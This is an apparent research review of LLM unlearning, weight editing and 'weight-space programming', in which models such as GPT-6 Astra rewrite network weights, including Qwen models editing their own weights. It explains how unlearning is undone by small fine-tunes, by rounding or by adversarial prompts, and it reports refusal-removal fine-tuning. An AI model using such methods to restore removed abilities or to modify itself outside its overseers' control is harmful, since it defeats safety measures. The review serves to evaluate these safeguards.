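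The test of Perl ability was to run the programs the model wrote. When RMU changed all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, the share of correct programs declined slowly from 93.9% at first, then fell from 45.5% to 11.4% between training steps 367 and 373. RepNoise, which pushes activations towards random noise, caused a sharp drop in a single step in all eight runs, and later checkpoints lost more than 20 percentage points in Bash, another programming language.

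Part of this abruptness may come from the test, because one wrong token can break a program. If a program has 100 tokens and the model gets each right with probability 0.99, about 37% of programs will be flawless. At 0.98, only 13% will. But token probabilities cannot be the full explanation, because NPO lowered the probability of correct programs to the same threshold as RepNoise and had much less effect on working code.

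Changing one layer gave a smoother decline. In all five runs, Proud and Fram found a checkpoint that had lost enough Perl ability without exceeding their damage limits, although they chose it after seeing the results. With wider edits, they found one in at most two of five runs. But all five single-layer models regained at least half of their lost performance after training on eight examples.

Small edits can also be lost when developers save the model. Training usually stores each weight as a 32-bit number, while released models often use a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps fewer digits. Near 0.0123, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.000061 apart, so a change of less than half that gap, or about 0.25% of the weight, disappears in rounding. In early Perl runs with gradient ascent and a variant of NPO, the probability of correct programs fell 2.3 to 7.2 times less in the saved models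 than in the models during training.

Rounding can weaken relearning as well. In the gentlest relearning runs, rounding the weights to 16 bits for evaluation erased 82% of the recovered Perl performance, but almost all of it survived after stronger training. The number of weight changes lost to rounding is a poor guide to behaviour. When Proud and Fram saved eight models fine-tuned to stop refusing, rounding erased 37% to 41% of the changes to individual weights, but the number of harmful requests each model answered changed by at most 8 out of 200. Developers therefore have to test the exact version that people will use.

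Finally, they tried four ways of finding where an ability resides before removing it:

- One method divided a 67-million-weight model into components and looked for those responsible for each of 34 facts. Weak edits left the facts intact and stronger ones damaged neighbouring facts or general text. Different facts sometimes led to the same components.
- A more targeted version lowered accuracy on film facts from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it damaged related facts. RMU removed far more, but without the same check for damage.
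- A method that edits interpretable features resisted relearning better than RMU. So did several edits to randomly chosen features.
- Resetting the input vectors for 140 names cut recall to 6%. Copying those vectors from another model restored it to as much as 82%, but the copied vectors carried facts of their own. They raised a model that had never learned the facts from 3% to 60%.

The shared components are direct evidence of entanglement, at least in a small model. The results as a whole are less decisive, because the experiments used harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities and many were exploratory. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training cannot by itself justify releasing the weights of a dangerous model.

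### Editing methods used for unlearning

An editing method can perform unlearning if the new answer is a refusal. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several editors with standard unlearning methods on 40 real-world facts that models had learned in pretraining. The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the model's reply. A good method scores low on the forget set and high on the retain set. In the table, DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know", and WISE is an editor that keeps its changes in a separate memory.

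| Method | Llama 2 7B, forget | Llama 2 7B, retain | Mistral 7B, forget | Mistral 7B, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.66 |

On Llama 2, AlphaEdit was clearly the best method. Its forget score rose to only 0.14 on reworded questions, compared with 0.42 for gradient difference. On Mistral, gradient difference forgot more and AlphaEdit retained more. Standard methods generally did better on facts the models had learned in fine-tuning.

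ROME ruined both models, but unlearning allows a workaround that ordinary editing does not, because every question can have the same refusal as its answer. Li and colleagues combined the questions in groups of five, which reduced 80 edits to 16. ROME and MEMIT then did almost as well as AlphaEdit, which fits the evidence that damage accumulates with each edit.

Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, set a stricter standard. They compared each unlearned model with one that had never seen the forgotten authors in TOFU, and a method passed if a statistical test found no significant difference between the two. None of the four standard methods passed. Gradient difference failed partly because it suppressed the forgotten answers so strongly that the suppression was itself a trace of the removed data. It gave those answers an average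 probability of about $10^{-31}$, while a model that had never seen them gave 0.148.

Two of the nine editing set-ups passed. ROME passed when the new answer was the word "dummy", but its score for general usefulness was 0.153, compared with 0.614 for the model that had never seen the authors. IKE passed when the new answers were incorrect, and scored 0.473. However, IKE only adds examples to the prompt, so it removes nothing from the weights. WISE also keeps the original weights, alongside a separate memory. Editors can give better refusals and sometimes a better balance between forgetting and retaining, but neither study's main comparisons include a relearning test.

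### When suppression may be enough

Relearning requires training the model, which users cannot do if they can only send it prompts. In that case, hiding knowledge may be safe enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that just making an ability harder to restore reduces risk, particularly for such closed models. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, calls suppression the more pragmatic choice because true removal often means changing every weight and is hard to guarantee. Deeb and Roger also accept that safety does not strictly require removal.

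A controlled service can also offer different models to different people. *The WMDP Benchmark* suggests giving ordinary users the unlearned model and approved researchers the original, so that unlearning does not hinder people who work on defence.

This argument weakens the case for changing the weights at all. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) found that a simple instruction in the prompt lowered WMDP scores to within 2% of those from SSD, an unlearning method, although RMU was stronger. A service can also filter requests and replies. Unlearning then has to be justified as an extra barrier for when the filters fail.

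Prompts alone may still recover knowledge that unlearning suppressed but did not remove. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) expects suppression to hold under standard conditions against people who have only prompt access, but warns that adversarial prompts may recover the suppressed knowledge. Deeb and Roger cite a case in which hand-written prompts succeeded against the unlearning method RMU after many automated attacks had failed. A developer can therefore easily overestimate the protection.

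Many companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the service. The experiments on sentence patterns suggest that harmless training data could restore removed knowledge by accident, and that a filter for dangerous topics would miss that data. A company that offers fine-tuning would have to retest each customer's model after fine-tuning.

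## Experiments that edit weights to make a model more able

Unlearning often leaves an ability in a model and blocks its use. An edit can also remove something that was blocking an ability. In experiments so far, most of the large gains from editing language models seem to have come this way, usually because the edited model finished more of its answers. None of these edits clearly gave a language model a new ability.

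The experiments use weight-space programming, in which a language model inspects a network's weights and rewrites them without gradient training. Takehi and colleagues at MIT introduced the term in November 2026. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to edit the weights.

### How GPT-6 Astra stopped a small model from looping

Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 800 million weights and an optional thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In that mode it often loops until it runs out of tokens, which its developers warn users about. On MATH-500, 93.0% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

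Astra worked in a Python session with the weights loaded. It could also make 50 forward passes, each running the model on a batch of problems or texts. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) notes that Astra's instructions mentioned looping as a possible problem but didn't explain how to fix it.

To make the edit Barry describes, Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each consisting of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran all eight through the model and subtracted the average residual-stream vector for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the loop direction $u$, the way the residual stream shifts when the model loops.

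Astra then edited the feed-forward weight matrices that write to the residual stream in layers 15 and 19. For a column $w$ of such a matrix, the number $u^\top w$ measures how far the column pushes the stream towards looping. The edit changes the column by

$$w \to w - \alpha\,(u^\top w)\,u$$

Suppose $u^\top w = a$. Since $u$ has length 1, the new column pushes along $u$ by $a - \alpha a$. At $\alpha = 1$ the push is zero. At $\alpha = 6$ it is $-5a$, so a column that used to push the model towards looping now pushes it away five times as hard. The part of the column perpendicular to $u$ stays the same.

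Astra tried several versions on practice problems, using a fresh batch each time:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | α | Accuracy on practice problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 9 |
| All columns | 1 | 33 |
| All columns | 2 | 43 |
| All columns | 3 | 48 |
| Random direction instead of $u$ | – | 12.5 |
| 64 columns per layer | 6 | 55 |

The random direction had little effect, so the gain depended on finding $u$. The final edit changed only the 64 columns in each layer that pushed hardest along $u$ on looping text. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit changed 131,072 weights in total, or 0.016% of the model.

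| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 21.0 | 62.3 |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit | 93.0 | 33.1 |

### Whether the model became better at mathematics

The share of MATH-500 answers that finished rose by 59.9 points, from 7.0% to 66.9%, while accuracy rose by 40.2 points. All the extra correct answers could therefore have come from answers that used to run out of tokens, if the model got about two thirds of the newly finished ones right. This calculation shows only that existing ability could explain the gain. A stronger test would be to prevent the loops without editing the weights and measure the model's accuracy.

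One such way is to run the model with thinking mode off, which is its default setting. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent re-run in which the unedited model scored between 44% and 52% with thinking off and the same token limit. Syed (2026) measured 41.0% in *A Bias in Disguise*. With thinking off, the unedited model thus scores about the same as the edited one, so the improvement on MATH-500 was not a capability gain.

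Syed also tested the edited model with thinking off. It scored 37.2% on MATH-500, slightly below the unedited model's 41.0%, and 57.3% on GSM8K, compared with 55.5%. In the same model, the edit therefore has no clear benefit when there are few loops to stop.

Thinking mode may still have helped on GSM8K, where the edited model scored 67.1% with thinking on and the unedited model scored 55.5% with thinking off. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different test settings. If the difference is real, the most likely reason is that training had taught the model to benefit from longer reasoning, but the loops had prevented it from doing so.

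Takehi and colleagues had Astra make the same attempt on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Its mathematics score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. The score had plenty of room to improve, so a ceiling cannot explain the failure. But Gemma comes from a different family and is a third of Qwen's size, and Astra may have missed a useful edit.

### Simpler ways to stop the loops

Maier praises Takehi and colleagues for releasing complete logs, but notes that Astra had only one run at each budget of forward passes. With 25 passes, the edited model scored only 14.1% on MATH-500 and 39.9% on IFEval, down from 49.0% on IFEval with 10 passes. A larger budget should not make an editor worse, so luck probably accounts for much of the difference. Maier also objects that they did not compare the edit with less compute-intensive ways to stop loops. Several people have since made such comparisons.

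Barry found that Astra needed 15 minutes to find $u$ and about 8 hours to decide which columns to change and by how much. Every changed column moves by some multiple of $u$, so the whole edit is the rank-one matrix $u v^\top$, where $v$ lists one number per column. If $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, the edit adds $(v \cdot h_t)\,u$ to the residual stream there. Barry chose $v$ with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem:

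$$\min_v \sum_j |v_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot h_t \le -\delta \ \text{on looping tokens}, \qquad |v \cdot h_t| \le \varepsilon \ \text{on productive tokens}$$

The first condition requires a push of at least $\delta$ away from looping, and the second allows almost no push during useful reasoning. Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to set most entries of $v$ to zero, so solving the program also selects the columns. Barry kept eight columns per layer and solved the program again for those. Each solution took about a minute. In a second version, Barry replaced Astra's hand-written texts with passages from Qwen's answers, which a simple repetition detector had labelled as looping or productive.

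| Edit | MATH-500 (%) | GSM8K (%) | IFEval (%) | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 | 0 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 | 16,291 |
| Linear program, automatic direction | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 | 16,271 |

The linear program also tests for entanglement, because it searches for an edit that affects looping tokens and leaves productive ones alone. No $v$ satisfied every condition, so Barry had to allow some violations and penalize them. Syed's measurements also show entanglement, since the columns that Astra edited write only 40% to 56% more along $u$ in looping text than in answers that finish. The edit therefore pushes useful reasoning about two thirds as hard as it pushes loops, and the same neurons clearly take part in both. The model still works after the edit, perhaps because its calculations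 depend mostly on directions other than $u$.

ZhiW, writing with three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argues that the edit is a form of activation steering, an existing technique, in which the strength of the push depends on the current activations. Barry's formula shows why the two are equivalent: changing the matrix by $u v^\top$ gives the same result as adding $(v \cdot h_t)\,u$ to its output. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive a more general equivalence between steering and weight changes, but it holds only to first order. Barry also reports that a steering vector has the same effect as the edit.

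The San Diego group improved on Astra's edit by training the vector that sets the strength of each push while keeping the direction fixed. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real answers. Barry's two versions differ in the same way, but only by about four points on each mathematics test.

Language model researchers already knew similar methods. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a competent researcher would have written looping and non-looping texts, found the difference and trimmed the weights responsible. Because the edit is equivalent to steering, it only pushes the residual stream along one direction. Such an edit can hardly contain a method for solving equations, so the rest of the network must already do the mathematics.

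Syed compared the edit with ordinary gradient training. Qwen answered problems from a training set with thinking off, and Syed rewrote the correct answers in the format of thinking mode, so all the mathematics in the training examples came from the model itself. Syed then trained only the weights with the largest gradients on these examples. At a limit of 4,096 tokens, the unedited model finished at most 2 of 500 answers and scored 15.4%. Training 140 weights raised the score to 39.0%. Training 1,398 weights gave a similar result with only 50 examples and about two minutes of training.

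The location of the trained weights mattered only when there were few of them. With 1,398 weights, training those with the largest gradients gave 42.9%, while training randomly placed ones gave 16.3%. With 139,750 weights, slightly more than Astra changed, random placement gave 43.4%. Training almost any set of weights that large can therefore stop the loops, much as Wang and Veitch could make a model more truthful through randomly chosen attention heads. The small share of weights Astra changed, 0.016%, is therefore weak evidence that looping arises in one specific part of the network.

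Many of the chosen weights multiply activations that stay nearly the same at every token. Changing these weights has almost the same effect as adding a constant vector, which Qwen's layers cannot otherwise do. Syed made a version of the edit confined to such weights, then replaced its weight changes with three fixed vectors. The vectors were the same for every problem, so they could not supply individual answers, yet they scored 45.8% on 96 problems, compared with 42.7% for the edit and 11.5% for the original model.

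The trained edit and Astra's turned out to work best together. At the full limit of 32,768 tokens, counting only finished answers as correct, Syed obtained these results on MATH-500:

| Edit | Answers finished (%) | Finished answers that were right (%) | Score (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's | 67.8 | 76.8 | 52.1 | 21,966 |
| Trained, 1,398 weights | 87.6 | 52.2 | 45.7 | 6,861 |
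| Astra's plus 139,750 trained weights at half strength | 91.8 | 67.8 | 62.2 | 11,523 |

The trained edit makes the model stop early, often with a wrong answer, while Astra's edit lets it reason for longer but leaves a third of the answers unfinished. Astra's edit is better only with a large token budget. At 4,096 tokens, it scores 6.7%, compared with 39.5% for the smaller trained edit. The combined edit gets some of the benefit of both. It scored 59.8% with the trained part at quarter strength, so the result doesn't depend on one particular setting.

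The score of 62.2% is higher than any reported for the unedited model with thinking off, so this result is the best candidate for a real gain in mathematics. Syed suggests that Astra's edit may improve how the model reasons. But the training data contained only answers that the model could already produce, and a model that thinks for longer and then stops may only be making better use of what it knows. Letting the unedited model answer each problem many times with thinking off would show how many of the extra problems it could already solve.

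### Small networks that did gain an ability

Takehi and colleagues have stronger evidence of new abilities, in much smaller networks. One network controlled a simulated car that had to back up before jumping over a ramp. After training with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, it failed in all 256 test episodes. Astra read its weights and a recording of one failure, then changed 3.5% of the weights in a single reply. The edited network succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

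This edit improved the network on a task it had never managed, so it is more plausibly a capability gain than the Qwen result, though it is only one edit on one task. Training had probably missed the improvement because reinforcement learning rewards only behaviour that the network produces, and a controller that never backs up far enough is never rewarded for doing so. The result is consistent with the optimisation explanation, which rules out only small improvements close to the trained weights, because 3.5% is a far larger share of a network than 0.016%.

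Astra also wrote whole networks, starting from weights of zero. Its network for the arcade game Breakout scored 517.4 points, compared with 25.3 for a network trained with PPO for 500 million steps. Its networks for two other games did less well against trained ones, nearly matching the score in Asterix and reaching about 60% of it in Seaquest. According to Maier, Astra first designed a program, such as one that predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, and then translated it into weights.

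Weights written in this way can hold a new skill if the editor can describe that skill as a short program. If the network starts empty, the new weights also have no other functions to disturb. Neither condition holds for general mathematical ability in a trained language model.

Astra could not read the larger networks as directly. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that Astra worked from raw weights alone only on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For Qwen, it wrote programs to analyse the weights and ran the model on practice problems. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to tell from the weights which version of Gemma had learned to flatter its users, and it failed in all four attempts. It succeeded in three out of three only after they let it see the model's attention patterns.

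### Sixteen searches for better weights

In a larger set of experiments, the results varied widely between runs. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports 16 searches that Astra carried out on Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Astra chose its edits using development questions and could keep the original weights if nothing seemed to help. Three of the searches had the same target, mathematics on the smaller model, and raised its held-out score by 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points.

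The most successful of the three experiments changed only 1,023 stored values, all in one column of a feed-forward matrix in layer 23. Astra compared the model's output vectors for words of doubt, such as "Wait" and "Maybe", with those for words of progress, such as "Therefore" and "Next". It then scaled the difference to length 1 and subtracted it from the column. The layer's output now shifts away from words of doubt in proportion to the activation of the neuron that feeds that column.

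The original model solved 6 of 48 practice problems, and the edited one solved 20. The model solved 10 after an edit of the same size in a random direction, and none when the chosen direction was reversed. The other two searches each changed more than a million values and gained less, so the number of changed weights is a poor guide to an edit's effect. After the best edit, the small model scored 37.8% on MATH-500, below the 41.0% that Syed measured for the unedited model with thinking off.

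The table shows the change in score on development questions for the best candidate in each search, then the held-out scores before and after editing. "Discarded" means Astra decided to keep the original weights. For mathematics on the small model, the table includes only the most successful search.

| Test | 0.8B, development | 0.8B, held-out (%) | 9B, development | 9B, held-out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
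| Mathematics | +43.75 | 8.35 → 37.80 | +29.69 | 97.70 → 97.35, discarded |
| GPQA Diamond, science | +13.67 | 25.25 → 29.67 | +6.25 | 80.05 → 81.06, discarded |
| MedXpertQA, medicine | +17.19 | 10.57 → 10.81, discarded | +6.82 | 34.57 → 33.46, discarded |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | +7.94 | 34.17 → 35.07, discarded | +4.63 | 82.89 → 82.15, discarded |
| IFEval, instructions | +43.75 | 21.40 → 58.12 | +13.89 | 89.30 → 91.14 |
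| SciBench, university science | +29.76 | 1.38 → 18.49 | +12.50 | 72.46 → 75.49 |
| SciCode, scientific programming | +38.89 | 0.00 → 0.00 | +16.67 | 1.54 → 3.08 |

The development gains greatly overstate the real improvement, partly because each is the best of many attempts. If an editor tried 20 changes that had no effect on accuracy, each on its own batch of 48 questions, and the model's true accuracy was 50%, the best score would typically be about 13 points too high. Token limits may also have contributed to the 29.69-point gain in mathematics on the 9B model. Astra could set a lower limit for its practice runs, and an edit that shortens answers would help under a tight limit but not under the full one.

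Hu and colleagues suggest that the small model gained more because it had more room to improve. This certainly matters in mathematics, where the 9B model already scored 97.70%, so no edit could have added more than 2.3 points. But room to improve does not guarantee a gain. On MedXpertQA, the small model could have gained almost 90 points and the 9B model 65, yet neither benefited.

Unfinished answers explain the pattern better than added skills do. The mathematics edit raised the small model's SciBench score by 20.10 points, more than the 17.11 points from the SciBench edit. On the 9B model, the SciBench edit raised IFEval to 91.51%, slightly above the 91.14% from the IFEval edit, and the IFEval edit did slightly better on SciBench than the SciBench edit. If each edit added a separate skill, it should do best on its own test, whereas an edit that removes a common obstacle, such as a tendency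 to ramble, should help wherever that obstacle occurs.

Counts of cut-off answers support the same conclusion. In a larger check of the IFEval edit on the 9B model, the number of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 58 to 2 out of 1,920, and correct answers rose by 32. The drop in cut-off answers could account for all of that gain.

On medical questions, one candidate edit reduced the small model's cut-off answers from 502 to 296 out of 3,072, but correct answers fell from 1,376 to 1,356. The model finished more of its answers, but mostly on questions it could not answer correctly. The small model solved none of 64 practice problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, before or after the mathematics edit.

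Few signs of a true capability gain remain. On SciCode, the 9B model solved only one more problem out of 65. The small model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 25.25%, which is about what random guessing would score with four options, and the mathematics edit raised it by a similar amount, to 28.28%.

The failed searches also fit the optimisation explanation better than the entanglement explanation, because the edits hardly changed even the scores they targeted. When Astra retested promising edits on the 9B model, the number of correct answers went from 261 to 259 out of 360 on GPQA and from 1,611 to 1,613 out of 1,792 on MMLU-Pro.

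This evidence is limited because Astra had only 50 requests per search and dropped harmful candidates early. In the search that produced the best mathematics edit, for instance, redirecting a different column cut correct answers from 6 out of 48 to 1. Anyone who saw only the final candidates would underestimate how often edits do damage.

### A model that edits its own weights

In the experiments with Astra, a much stronger model did the editing. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead let models in the Qwen3.5 family edit themselves. Each model could read and change a copy of its weights, run that copy up to 20 times and compare the copy's answers with the original's. The system blocked gradients and optimisers.

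The largest model, with 27 billion weights, improved. It submitted an edit in three of its eight sessions and withdrew its edit in the other five. Fan and colleagues tested the edits on 490 held-out mathematics problems, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens. The original model scored 57.2%. The edit from the second session raised this to 61.3%, and the edit from the eighth raised it to 63.8%, a gain of 6.6 points. Both gains are far too large to be due to chance.

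The best edit simply added 0.5 to the time-step bias throughout every linear-attention layer, a type of layer that keeps a running memory of the text so far. The bias helps set how quickly that memory fades. Raising it probably makes old text fade sooner, which could weaken a loop. Such a uniform edit is more like changing a setting than writing a new skill into the network.

An earlier session, which lacked the extra check on reserved problems, produced a more targeted edit. The model compared its activations at layer 8 in 20 answers that finished and 20 that ran out of tokens, and found the direction that separated them. It then removed 5% of that direction from the layer's two output matrices. This raised held-out accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3%, a barely statistically significant gain.

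Here too, the main change was that more answers finished. When that session began, 80.5% of the model's practice answers ran out of tokens at the 4,096 limit, but 96% of those that finished were correct. On one held-out problem, the original model repeated a single sentence 549 times and never answered, while the edited model reached the answer. Fan and colleagues emphasise that their edit needs no extra computation per answer, unlike methods that give a model more time to think. Identifying a capability gain would still require comparing the edited model with the unedited one run at a higher token limit or with its thinking mode off.

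The paper also presents the work as a step towards models that keep improving themselves. Accuracy rose with each edit the model submitted, but every session started from the original weights, so the eighth session's edit was better than the second's but did not build on it. The experiment did not test whether a model can stack such edits, and the damage that accumulates from repeated factual edits is a reason to doubt that it can.

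Smaller models in the family failed at the same task. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights, scored zero in its own tests and then withdrew the changes. The 9-billion-weight model also tried noise and submitted an edit that reduced its held-out accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Poor editing is the most likely cause, since Astra edited the same 9-billion-weight model without breaking it and slightly improved its scores on three tests.

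## Experiments that repair damage of a known kind

When an editor fails to make a model more capable, there may have been no better set of weights to find. Experimenters can rule this out by planting faults in a working network. They change some of its weights in a known way and give the damaged copy to an editor. The original differs from the copy only in those weights, so a better set is known to exist, and a failed repair means that the editor missed it.

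These experiments test how reliable the editors are. They do not directly test the optimisation explanation, because training never settled on the damaged weights. If editors often miss improvements that certainly exist, the failed searches by Hu and colleagues are weaker evidence that training had left no improvements to find. The original network differs from the damaged one in few weights, but reordering columns can change each of those weights a great deal, so the original may lie far outside the region where the loss expansion holds.

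### Faults that mask one another

In *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent (a language model that writes and runs its own code) planted two or three faults in each of 42 public pretrained networks, changing at most 3% of each network's weights. The networks had between 1 million and 230 million weights and did jobs such as modelling language, classifying images and recognising speech. The faults moved weights, reordered them or flipped their signs, but deleted nothing. The agent also had to show that it could undo the faults with the tools the repairers would have.

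Nineteen models then tried to repair the networks. They had 25 minutes and 50 forward passes for each one and could not use gradients. Their instructions did not mention any damage, but gave the original's score as that of another network with the same design. Faro and colleagues measured how much of the lost performance came back on hidden test data:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{repaired} - \text{damaged}}{\text{original} - \text{damaged}}$$

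If damage cuts a classifier's accuracy from 71% to 12% and a repair raises it to 49%, the recovery is 37/59, or 63%.

GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of the model that stopped Qwen from looping, recovered 80% of the loss on average. GPT-6.2 Sol came second with 49%, and most of the others recovered between 10% and 38%. On 11 of the problems, no model recovered three quarters of the loss.

Agents usually located the faults. Thirteen of the 19 models edited a damaged weight or named a damaged layer in at least two thirds of their attempts. The most common failure was to change a damaged weight and then undo the change, and in 85% of these cases the change had not improved the score.

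This is a generous measure of locating a fault, because an agent naming layers at random would have picked a damaged one 41% to 66% of the time. The models did only 4 to 26 percentage points better. An edit can also change the right weight in the wrong way. Even so, many agents evidently abandoned correct first steps.

The score did not change because the faults masked one another. Faro and colleagues wanted problems in which correcting any one fault recovered less than 20% of the loss. Their example is a small network that recognises handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. One fault makes six of its 16 first-layer units respond to the mirror image of their usual pattern. The other makes the second layer read those six outputs in the wrong order. Either fault alone cuts accuracy to between 63% and 68%. Both together do hardly any more damage, because one fault is enough to make the six signals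 misleading, so correcting only one gains almost nothing.

The full repair needs little information once the editor knows what kind of fault to look for. Picking the six mirrored units out of 16 takes about 13 bits, and working out their order takes about 9 more. The rest of the skill is still in the weights so, by the information argument, restoring it should be much easier than writing it.

But an editor who keeps only the changes that raise the score will not find such a repair. Twenty candidate edits give 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, far too many to test with 50 forward passes, so the editor needs some other sign of progress. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both corrected the first of two faults in a text classifier and saw no gain. Claude dropped the correction, but Astra kept it because the repaired layers now looked like the healthy ones, and went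 on to restore the network.

An improvement to an undamaged model could also require several changes at once. An editor that tested them one by one would wrongly conclude that they don't help. Gradient descent can change many weights together, but it follows the slope of the loss and may stall where the loss is flat. How often ordinary models need such combined changes is unknown, because Faro and colleagues told the agent that planted the faults to choose ones that had to be corrected together for the model to improve.

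More time helped a great deal. On nine of the problems, three models had these average recoveries:

| Model | 5 minutes (%) | 25 minutes (%) | 2 hours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 11 | 25 | 83 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 28 | 50 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 27 | 58 |

The two-hour runs also allowed 1,000 forward passes instead of 50. Gemini's median run used 93, so the extra passes may account for part of its improvement. Many of the failures at 25 minutes were due to the limits on time and passes, since the same model could find the repair when those limits were raised.

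### Restoring behaviour and restoring weights

A repair can restore a model's correct answers without restoring its original weights. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose a column of weights is (1, 2) and the damage adds (3, 0), which makes it (4, 2). An editor who knows the exact damage can subtract it and recover (1, 2). If the editor knows only that the damage is horizontal, they can remove the column's whole horizontal part, an operation called projection. This gives (0, 2), which removes the damage but also the 1 in the original column.

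They measure weight error as the remaining distance from the original weights divided by the size of the damage. It is 0 for an exact repair and 1 for the damaged model before any repair. In the example, the projected column is 1 away from the original and the damage had length 3, so the error is about 0.33.

Bolla and colleagues planted such faults in five small language models with 70 million to 500 million weights. They added multiples of one direction to 64 columns in each of two layers. In the main version of the fault, this pushed the model towards words of hesitation and away from the right answers. The test was to complete sentences with adjectives such as "hot" or "cold". A language model acting as editor examined the damaged model's outputs and summaries of its weights, then chose which layers to edit, how to estimate the direction of the damage and how much of it to remove. Ordinary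 software then carried out the projection.

For comparison, a fixed recipe made the same kind of edit without a language model. It estimated the direction by comparing a layer's output at the answer with its output over the preceding text. A second comparison used LoRA fine-tuning on 32 examples of the task. The table gives accuracy averaged over three versions of the fault for the three models that the fault disabled on this test.

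| Model | Original (%) | Damaged (%) | Fixed recipe (%) | Language model's choice (%) | LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135M | 75.0 | 2.1 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 87.0 |
| Pythia, 70M | 70.3 | 0.0 | 66.1 | 65.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 500M | 76.6 | 0.0 | 54.2 | 76.6 | 89.6 |

On SmolLM2 and Pythia, the fixed recipe did as well as the one chosen by the language model acting as editor. The editor's advantage on Qwen2.5 came from a single run. After its first attempt in that run, the edited model answered only 6 of 64 questions correctly, so the editor estimated the direction from the weights instead, which raised the score to 49. This second recipe also averaged 76.6% on Qwen2.5 when software applied it every time, but it scored zero on Pythia. The editor therefore helped by picking a recipe that suited the model. A script that tried five recipes and kept the best did nearly as well, scoring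 74.5%, 66.1% and 75.5% on the three models.

The language model's edits left weight errors of only 0.06 to 0.07 on these three models, so they nearly restored the weights as well as the behaviour. When the fault covered four layers, SmolLM2 reached 76.6% accuracy after repair, slightly above the original, with a weight error of 0.26.

LoRA did not bring the weights any closer to the original. On SmolLM2, it left the fault in place and added a change that compensated for it, so the weight error was 1.01 even though accuracy was above the original model's. LoRA also made the model worse at predicting other text. On a set of technical sentences, perplexity was 66.4 for the original model, 66.3 after projection and 184.3 after LoRA. Training on so few examples could cause some of this harm by itself, but when Bolla and colleagues removed the fault before applying LoRA, perplexity was only 68.0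 and accuracy rose to 95.3%. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from training around a fault that was still there.

A repair can be complete even when the weights still differ greatly from the originals, because networks with different weights can compute the same function. Faro and colleagues therefore scored repaired networks by their performance alone. Restoring the exact weights guarantees that all the old behaviour returns, whereas a good score on one test is much weaker evidence. Developers who repair a deployed model usually have only scores to judge the repair by.

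Bolla and colleagues also combined faults in an attention head, in the scale of two layers and in a set of columns. Pythia's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 1.0%. Correcting any one fault raised it to between 1.6% and 6.8%, while correcting all three raised it to 63.5%. On Qwen2.5, however, correcting the scale alone raised accuracy from 46.4% to 80.7%, and the other two corrections added nothing. So faults can mask one another even when they weren't chosen to do so, but the effect varies a lot between models. Across all five models, the language model and a script choosing among the same three candidate repairs both restored average accuracy to 71.2%, close to the original 71.9%.

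### What the editor can work out from the weights

The faults in these experiments leave the original information in the network, but an editor may still lack the information needed to choose a repair. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, tested this with WEBench, a set of 210 tasks that involve building, changing or analysing small networks. GPT-6 Astra could write programs to study the weights and could run a network up to 50 times, but could not train anything. The results depended strongly on what determined the right answer:

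| What determines the right answer | All tasks, passed | Repair tasks, passed |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 | 59 of 59 |
| The weights and a stated statistical model | 256 of 271 | – |
| Behaviour on unseen real data | 514 of 742 | 25 of 79 |

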